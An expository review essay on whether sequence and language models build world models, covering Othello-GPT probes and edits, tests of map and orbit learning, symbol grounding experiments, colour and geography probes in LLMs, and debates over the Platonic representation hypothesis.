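Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network encoded the board linearly. Earlier linear probes had performed poorly, suggesting a non-linear encoding, because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes classified about 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

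The linear probes did poorly on black and white because whether a disc marked "mine" is black depends on whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a direction that indicates black on one turn indicates white on the next. A linear probe for black and white can find the empty squares but has to more or less guess the colour of the rest, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can learn the product. About 47% of squares were occupied, so guessing would give an error rate of about 23.5%, roughly what the linear probes scored.

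Edits also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction, which should erase a disc, reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. This is stronger evidence than steering usually gives, because the output had to match a particular set of legal moves, and adding an arbitrary direction is very unlikely to achieve that.

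Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. The network itself therefore seems to use the categories "mine" and "yours", which suit the task because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. A spectator would more naturally label the pieces black and white, but anyone who had tried only those labels would have wrongly concluded that the network had no linear code for the board.

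Some of the board is easy to predict, however. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probe with a baseline that knows who placed each disc but ignores every change of colour. The linear probe has an accuracy of 0.99 and recovers 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline, so the network has computed most of the colour changes, which are the hard part. This matters because the definition of a world model that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 has a "learned" condition, which excludes anything an equally simple function could read from the input.

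The main results have held up in later work. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes and got near-perfect edits. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching activations to the board without supervision, and the models had learned similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a study that found a linear board code even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, though the code was stronger in deeper networks.

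Researchers who train a separate probe for every square treat "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" as unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and looks for structure that the probes' directions share. Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique of connectionism calls for this kind of evidence, since they wanted to know whether a network's states have reusable parts.

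### A bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT must work out the board differently from a person following the game, who would update it after every move. The board after move 40 depends on 39 earlier updates, and the network has only eight layers, too few to make those updates one at a time.

Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 concluded that the network probably uses a large collection of local rules of thumb, though they could not rule out a more general algorithm alongside them. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in the second layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is "mine", which later layers have to correct. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal.

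The edits show that the network represents the state of the board and uses it, even if it computes that state with a mixture of shortcuts. The "bag of heuristics" that people often cite as evidence against a world model is therefore better evidence against a general representation of the rules.

The shortcuts do matter late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often identifies the legal moves before the layer where the whole board is correct. Few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits still worked in this half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use the board as well as the cues. It does become less reliable near the end. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking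 only its top choice. The total was low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58.

### Two routes to the same place

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model, because in some games nearly every move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

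They therefore proposed two tests of longer sequences. If two openings lead to the same state, a network should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two openings lead to different states, some continuation should be legal after only one of them, and the network should know which. They call this distinction. Besides the two versions of Othello-GPT, they tested transformers that they had trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Some of these learned from shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and others from random walks through the streets. A perfect score is 1:

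| Training data | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random moves | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championships | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT by replacing some of each model's moves with random legal ones. A probe can read more than 90% of the squares correctly from the version trained on championship games, but its share of fully legal games fell from 100% to 66% when each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, and to 5% when the chance was 10%. The version trained on random legal moves, which is behind the best-known results, stayed at 97% or above. A probe can thus read most of the board from a network that still makes illegal moves when play departs from its training games.

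The Manhattan models look just as good. Nearly all their next turns are legal, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes are the shortest possible. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained flyovers that don't exist and streets with impossible orientations. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors alone don't explain the model's mistakes.

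The compression score is strict, however, because a pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that is plausible under the model after one route but has a probability below 1% after the other. The random-walk model scored only 0.50, but its imperfect map was still good enough for 97% of its routes to be valid when random detours replaced half its turns.

The Othello comparison can't show whether random data teach a network more about its world than purposeful data do, because the random-move games also outnumbered the championship games by more than a hundred to one. The Manhattan results are a little more informative. A third model trained on 31 million near-shortest routes, about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model had, did no better on compression. Variety seems to matter as well as quantity.

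### Does an orbit model know about gravity?

A network that has learned how a domain works should learn new tasks in that domain more easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a trained network on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. Then they check whether the network gives the same answer for inputs that share a state and different answers for inputs that don't.

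Their main example was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas they found made no physical sense, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different one. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

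Part of this test may be unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the training sequences contain very little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. That doesn't explain why the answers did not fall with the square of the distance.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so before training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings only roughly (R² of about 0.86). A network with such a rough representation of distance is unlikely to learn a law that depends on it.

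Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the transformer learned then depended on how far back it could look. With a long history it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. When it could see only the last two positions, it developed representations of force. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

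next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so two positions and the force are all that a prediction needs. The original failure therefore reflects choices about input and context, and does not show that transformers can't learn such laws. It also shows that excellent predictions leave open which of several models of the world a network has learned. Kepler's ellipses are a perfectly good model of where planets go.

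The 2025 results for Othello seem harder to reconcile with the successful edits. A transformer pretrained on the game was no more consistent across inputs that share a board than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71), and it was worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 against 0.84). Vafa and colleagues found that the networks they tested tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned one type of network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

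These tests and the edits measure different things. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can draw on anything in the activations. This includes which discs have just changed colour, which can differ between two routes to the same board. A network might represent the board and use it to choose moves without relying on it to learn something new. The edits are more direct evidence of what an activation represents, while the inductive bias probe is more relevant to whether a trained network will generalise to new problems.

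### Scenes and speech

Othello-GPT has only one kind of input, so it can't show how a word becomes connected with anything else. Wu, Ma and colleagues built a small world to study this in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (ICML 2026). They used CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children that also describe what is going on, such as "runs to toy box". Every word has one token for scene descriptions and a separate one for speech. The network therefore starts with the "book" in a description and the "book" that someone says as unrelated as "book" and "horse", and has to learn any connection between them during training.

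The test uses 100 common nouns with ten templates each. In one template, the scene says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The question is whether the network gives the spoken word "book" a higher probability here than when the scene mentions a toy. The measure is based on surprisal, s = −log P, which is high when the network considers a word unlikely. For a noun v, the grounding information gain is

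G(v) = (1/N) Σₙ (1/M) Σᵤ [ s(spoken v | template n, scene u) − s(spoken v | template n, scene v) ]

where N is the 10 templates and M is the 99 other nouns u that can replace v in the scene. Suppose the network gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after the matching scene and 0.05 after a scene with a toy. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 1.61 and 3.00, so this pair contributes 1.39, the logarithm of 0.20/0.05. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 would contribute the same amount. The gain measures how much the scene helps, whether or not the network would actually say the word.

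Wu and colleagues trained each type of network five times with different random seeds. In transformers, surprisal after mismatched scenes soon levelled off while surprisal after matching scenes kept falling, so the gain grew throughout training. At first it was largest for nouns whose two tokens often appeared near each other in the training data. That correlation later weakened while the gain kept growing, and they take this as evidence that the networks learned something beyond memorised co-occurrence. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because once even the rarer pairs had appeared often enough, frequency would predict the gain less well even if the network had learned every pair by association.

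In a 12-layer transformer, the connection runs mainly through attention heads around the seventh and eighth layers. These heads, which Wu and colleagues call aggregate heads, carry information from the scene token to the position where the network predicts the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps there were about seven per prompt. Setting their outputs to zero raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the right word fell from about 0.8% to 0.4%. Disabling the same number of random heads left the surprisal at 4.76, but most heads probably have little to do with the task. The "gather" heads in earlier layers, which collect information at the scene token, are a better comparison, and disabling them did not worsen the network's predictions either.

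Another version used photographs instead of scene descriptions. The network received vectors for patches of each picture from DINOv2, a vision model trained without any text, and learned from dialogues about the pictures. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over the object being discussed. The gain was smaller but followed the same course. After 300,000 steps, disabling the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while disabling random heads raised it to 8.11. At 20,000 steps, disabling either set had almost the same effect, so the aggregate heads acquired their role during training.

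LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, hardly showed the effect, and their small gains became more closely tied to co-occurrence as training went on. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because an LSTM compresses everything it has read into one running state and can't look up an earlier item by its content. Compression alone can't explain the result, because Mamba-2, a newer design that also keeps a fixed-size running state, did learn the connection.

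### Is this Harnad's problem?

Harnad asked how symbols could get their meaning from something other than symbols. In the text version of the testbed, the scene token for "book" is also an arbitrary symbol. Learning that it goes with the spoken "book" is like learning from a bilingual dictionary without being able to read either language. Wu and colleagues partly concede this, saying that one can naturally view these experiments as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols are connected with one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière would call this relational grounding. The experiment doesn't answer Harnad's question, but it reveals a mechanism for association that a grounded system would probably also need.

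The photographs come closer to grounding, because a patch vector depends on the light that reached a camera from a real book and varies continuously with the picture, much like the "iconic" representations in Harnad's design. Searle would reply that the network has only received more numbers. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, grounding depends on what training selected for. Training kept the aggregate heads because they helped predict what people said about a picture, and people mostly said what was in it. The heads therefore arguably have a function that concerns objects, although, as with CLIP, one could also say that they only match pictures with words.

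The photographs do not test Harnad's next step, the "categorical" representations. Painting over an object shows that the network responds to something in that region, but not whether it would respond the same way to an unusual-looking book, or to a box of the same shape and colour.

### From small worlds to large models

Othello-GPT refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn nothing except surface statistics. It does not show how often large models learn more than that, because Othello is an unusually favourable case. The moves determine the board completely, and 20 million random games cover the possibilities broadly. Ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes. People also write it for a purpose, which makes it more like the championship games that produced the incoherent network than the random ones.

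The board game also doesn't test whether a network can refer to things outside its data. A program generated the random games and nobody played them on a real board, so the state that the network tracks is a fact about the sequence of moves itself. If a text-only model had states about rivers, those states would concern something that the text only partly determines.

Some newer small worlds are more ambiguous. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains transformers on several sets of rules at once, so the same moves can lead to different boards. The network then has to infer which rules apply, much as a language model must when it moves between fiction and news.

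Direct evidence from large models is thinner. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. Wu and colleagues looked for aggregate heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model for images and text, and found many with the same pattern of attention, but they did not test the effect of disabling them. LLaVA's image vectors come from CLIP, which learned from captions, so some of the connection between pictures and words existed before the vectors reached the language model.

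## Comparing the geometry of activations with the world, with people and across models

Ordinary text leaves out most of what it describes, but it may still preserve how things are related. People use the word "navy" in much the same sentences as "blue", and less often in the same sentences as "orange". A text-only model could learn from this that navy is closer to blue than to orange. If it learned enough such relations, its activations for colour words would have roughly the same arrangement as the colours. Researchers test for this by comparing the distances between a model's activations with distances taken from the world, from people's judgements or from a different kind of model. Laakso and Cottrell earlier made the same kind of comparison between pairs of small networks.

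### Colour words and colours

One common score uses only the order of the distances. Suppose that red's neighbours, from nearest to furthest, are orange, purple, green and blue to the human eye, and orange, green, purple and blue in a model's activations. Four colours make six pairs, and the two lists agree on the order of five of them. Kendall's τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

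τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Another method fits a linear map from the activations to the colours' coordinates. Each of BERT's activation vectors has 768 numbers, so such a map can fit any arrangement of a few dozen colours perfectly, and its accuracy is informative only on colours that weren't used to fit it.

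*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) applied both methods to BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The researchers recorded activations for one-word colour terms and compared them with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. Williams describes the matches as modest but statistically significant. Baselines built from word co-occurrence matched CIELAB almost as well as the language models did, so a transformer was not needed for much of the match.

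The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. Earlier research on colour naming had found that people communicate warm colours more precisely, so the difference may come from how people write about colours.

### Turning the compass round

If a model has learned how a set of words relate to one another, a few examples of what the words stand for should be enough for it to infer the rest. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, using four sizes of GPT-2 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They looked only at the models' answers, not at activations. A prompt showed small grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with a word such as "north" or "east", and then asked for the label of a grid whose correct label was "south" or "west". For colours, the prompt paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify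 a colour on a screen.

GPT-3 had probably met tables of colour codes in its training data, so it might simply remember the answers. Patel and Pavlick controlled for this by rotating the worlds. Someone lost in the woods who is wrongly told that east is north will infer that west is south, because the relation between the two words survives the mistake. In a rotated world every label is wrong but all the relations are preserved. In a random world they shuffled the labels, which destroys the relations too. These are GPT-3's scores on words that the prompt had not labelled:

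| Words | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms (6) | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions (8) | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours (367) | 23% | 21% | 11% | about 0% |

Rotation barely lowered accuracy, so GPT-3 was relying on relations rather than remembered pairs. It was still wrong most of the time, and the GPT-2 models did little better than guess on directions. The scoring was also generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". This probably explains how GPT-3 could score 11% on colours with random labels. That 11% is therefore the fair baseline for the 21% score.

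GPT-3's wrong answers were often close to the right colour. The colours it named were on average 96 units away in RGB space, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random.

The "world" in these experiments was text, as Patel and Pavlick acknowledge. GPT-3 connected words with strings of digits, not with actual colours. The experiments give an estimate of how much outside help a text-only model would need to ground its words. Harnad's dictionary learner might need someone to explain only a few of the words.

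### A map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for an actual map. They ran the names of places, people and works through Meta's Llama-2 models, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

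| Names | Number | R² | Error | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

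The last two columns address an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. Llama-2 might represent only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for "in France", another for "in Peru" and so on, and have no map. A linear probe could then learn to add 46 degrees of latitude for France and subtract 9 for Peru, so the geography would be in the probe rather than the model.

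To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without one country, or one century for the historical figures, and then tested it on what they had left out. They measured error as the share of other items that the probe placed closer to an item's true position than it placed the item itself, so random predictions would score 0.5. For places in the world, the error more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. For places in New York, where they left out one borough at a time, it rose to 0.43, close to random. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because directions for larger regions, such as "in South America", could produce the same result.

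They also found that probes with a hidden layer performed barely better than linear ones, and concluded that the models encode space and time linearly. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a linear code for spatial relations too, in which the directions for different relations combine consistently, though it covered only a limited set of relations. Longitude is hard to encode along a straight direction because 180° east and 180° west are the same line but would fall at opposite ends. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found that longitude seems to have a non-linear code in the embeddings it examined.

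### How far word associations go

Texts about places in the same region tend to mention the same languages, foods, weather and politicians, and texts about people who lived in the same century tend to mention the same events. A probe could use these associations to place names on a map even if the model had not built one. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. He replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors such as word2vec's, which are learned only from which words occur near each other, and averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Linear probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

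Averaged vectors can't tell London in Ontario from London in England. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors trained on Wikipedia that belong to a particular place or person. On the names that had one, they compare with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 as follows:

| | Vectors for places and people | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R² for latitude and longitude | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.89 and 0.90 |
| Median error for places | 2,448 km | 758 km |
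| R² for year of death | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Median error for year of death | 109 years | 84 years |

The comparison favours the static vectors in one respect, because each vector is already matched to a specific place, whereas Llama-2 has to infer from the name which London is meant. But the comparison still makes a high R² much less persuasive. Barenholtz also calculated that predicting the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. That is better than any Llama-2 probe, even though this method would give Marseille and Paris the same position.

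Llama-2's activations do contain some information about where places lie within a country. Within countries, the latitudes a probe predicted from them correlated at 0.35 with the true ones, compared with 0.06 for one set of averaged word vectors. Barenholtz considers this advantage modest, but the within-country correlation rose to 0.55 when he removed everything in the activations that identified the country and trained a new probe on the remainder. The original probe seems to have captured less of the local layout because nearly all the variation in the data is between countries.

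But when he left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average position. Llama-2 probes did slightly better than guessing on left-out periods of history (an R² of 0.19), and static vectors did worse.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why word counts contain information about where places are. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of words for times. The paper proves that this is enough for a linear probe to recover positions and dates from word embedding models, and finds the same patterns in larger models.

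This explanation makes a language model's map less impressive, and much of the map may not count as a world model under the "learned" condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed. It does less to weaken the idea that the map is about the world, because physical distances cause the pattern in the text, which in turn causes the arrangement of the activations. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this kind of indirect connection, provided that the model also uses the information and that training kept it because of that use.

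### Does anything depend on the map?

Gurnee and Tegmark began to test whether models use the information that probes find. They found single neurons in Llama-2-7B whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When the model was given a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19", fixing this neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. Switching off a "space" neuron worsened predictions most in sentences such as one calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". These are selected examples, and a neuron may help to choose a decade or a continent without using a position on a line or a map.

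In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited whole activations in GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They gave it prompts such as "Paris is located in the country of" and shifted the city's activation until the position predicted by a probe was closer to the true one. The share of countries the model named correctly rose by only 0.0018. When they shifted the activation away from the true position, the model got almost every country wrong.

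They attribute the difference to the model already being close to its best, so more accurate positions could hardly help. But edits away from the true position have no natural limit, and eighty steps could move the decoded position off the globe and the activation far outside its normal range. That might ruin the answer regardless of what the activation encodes. The test included no random edits of the same size for comparison.

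In a more specific edit, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activation towards the position of Buenos Aires. They then used a classifier trained on the model's last layer to name the country. Its scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as one would expect if later layers used the position. The change was too small to alter the classifier's answer.

### Models and people rate the same words

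Most concepts don't have coordinates as colours and cities do, but researchers can compare models' representations of them with people's judgements. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of ratings covering about 4,442 words. In one, 829 people rated words on seven features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, such as smell, and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands or torso.

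Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. People disagree about such questions, so the standard was how well one person's ratings correlate with another's. The table counts the features on which a model agreed with individual people at least about as well as they agreed with one another:

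| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

They also compared whole patterns of ratings, in which "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses" even though all three have a smell. Agreement was again highest for features that are neither sensory nor motor. For the two OpenAI models, agreement was clearly lowest on motor features, but for Google's models it was no lower on motor features than on sensory ones. The ratings had been public for years, and the models may have been trained on some of them. That would probably have raised agreement on every kind of feature, so it doesn't explain the gap.

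Images seemed to help, as GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 for features that people rated as more closely associated with vision. This association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. But the newer models differ from the older ones in many ways besides images, as Xu and colleagues recognise. Images can hardly explain the improvement on taste, which has almost no association with vision. On their measure of the gap between a model and people, taste fell from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4.

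The study compares the numerical ratings that models write, and a model might encode the smell of a rose in its activations without being able to rate it on a five-point scale. Still, the result fits Harnad's expectation better than Piantadosi and Hill's. Text seems to convey how people feel about things more fully than what it is like to handle them.

### From pictures into a language model

If a vision model and a language model arrange things in similar ways, a simple map should be able to translate one's activations into the other's. Jack Merullo and colleagues tested this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They used captioned pictures to train a linear map from an image encoder to the language model GPT-J, leaving the weights of both models unchanged. The map turned the encoder's output for a picture into vectors that GPT-J received in place of word embeddings. GPT-J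 could then describe the picture and answer questions about it roughly as well as some systems whose encoder and language model were trained together.

Of the three encoders compared, CLIP had learned from captions, a second from category labels, and BEIT without any language. All three were equally good at conveying properties such as an animal's size. BEIT was worse at conveying exactly which animal it was, so GPT-J might confuse a hippo with an elephant.

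The results for BEIT are the most relevant to grounding, because neither BEIT nor GPT-J had been trained on the other's kind of data. A linear map can rotate, stretch and flatten a space but can't rearrange it arbitrarily, so some of the match must have existed before the map was trained. But the map was trained on captions that matched pictures with words, and GPT-J has many layers that can compensate for imperfect input.

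### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that such matches are part of a general trend. They hypothesized that networks with different training data, designs and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this comparison, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same objects.

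Their theoretical argument starts from co-occurrence. Suppose that the world consists of events, and that a picture or a sentence records each event without loss. A network that learns which observations tend to occur close together can end up representing the similarity of a and b by

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

which is high when they occur together more often than chance would predict. The probabilities belong to the events, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text should arrive at the same similarities. On this view co-occurrence is how a model learns about the world, and not a rival explanation as it is for Barenholtz. The argument depends on the assumption that nothing is lost, and a sentence about a sunset leaves out most of what a photograph of it contains.

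Their main evidence came from a score called mutual nearest neighbours. One takes a set of pictures with captions, gives the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and checks whether each item has the same neighbours in both. With invented data for five items and two neighbours each:

| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
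| wolf | dog, cat | forest, cat | 1 |
| cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| forest | mountain, cat | mountain, wolf | 1 |
| mountain | forest, cat | forest, wolf | 1 |

The two models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. Two unrelated models would score about 0.5, since each item's neighbours are drawn from only four others.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and measured what share of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, far above the 0.01 expected by chance, but it still means that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

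### What happens to the score at scale

The choice of score affects the result. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding "a very weak trend" with centred kernel alignment, which compares all the similarities at once. It adds that researchers still don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging towards.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size alone can raise these scores. In a space with many more dimensions than there are items, even random points are nearly the same distance apart, so the tables of similarities for two unrelated networks begin to look alike. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be high. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with those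 they got after shuffling how the items were paired.

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained significant, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. This result led to the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which things are close to each other. This is a problem for Churchland's view that two networks share a concept when it has the same position in both spaces, since that position depends on distances.

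*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the neighbour-score comparison with up to a million captioned pictures instead of 1,024, and found that the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models weakened as the set grew. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the score falls at least partly because the set is larger. With more pictures, each picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions.

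This effect can be large. Suppose that two models agree perfectly on which of 100 subjects a picture belongs to, and on nothing else. With 1,100 pictures spread evenly over the subjects, each picture has ten others on its subject, and the score is 1. With 110,000 pictures, each has 1,099 others on its subject. Each model's choice of ten is then in effect random, and the score for the same two models falls to about 0.009. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the set, and a high score on a small set may reflect only agreement about broad subjects.

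*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that models converge on structure more than on exact geometry. Part of its evidence comes from comparing the shortest tree that joins all the items in each space. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models share. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with one neighbour.

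### Matching without a dictionary

All these scores require knowing which caption goes with which picture. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell introduced vec2vec, a method that translates between the embeddings of two text models without paired examples. They trained the translator on different texts for each model. The two main requirements were that translated vectors be indistinguishable from the target model's own and that a vector translated there and back return to where it started. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the vectors the target model would have produced, where 1 means the same direction.

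Points in two networks can be matched without known pairs when the distances within each network fit only one pairing. In the earlier invented example, red, purple and blue formed a triangle with sides in the ratio 3 to 4 to 5 in both networks. Only one pairing of the corners makes the sides agree, so the corners can be matched without knowing which point is purple. If the triangles were equilateral, all six pairings would fit equally well.

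This is relevant to Bender and Koller's test, in which a model trained only on English text and unlabelled photographs is asked questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. No labels link the words to the pictures, but if the two arrangements are similar and irregular enough, they can be matched by shape. Vec2vec doesn't show this, because it mostly links models trained on similar text. In 2025, Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried the harder task of matching vision and language models without paired examples. They succeeded for many small sets of categories, but this falls far short of answering questions about a picture.

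### Making the correspondence do some work

A match between a system's activations and the world is as trivial as one between books on a shelf and the kings of England, unless the system exploits it. Williams argues that to establish that a language model exploits such a match, researchers need to show that later processing responds to the relations between activations, not just to each activation separately, and that the model succeeds because those relations match the world.

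A 2024 study by Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick offers some evidence on the first question. When a language model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, some of its layers added a particular vector to the activation. The researchers added the same vector while the model processed other countries, and it pushed "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though the edit had no effect in 37% of cases. The model thus seems to use a constant offset between countries and capitals, which is a relation between activations.

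The second question is harder because the answer depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Before the move, the same offset worked equally well for both tasks, so no measurement of the activations could have shown which match explained the model's success.

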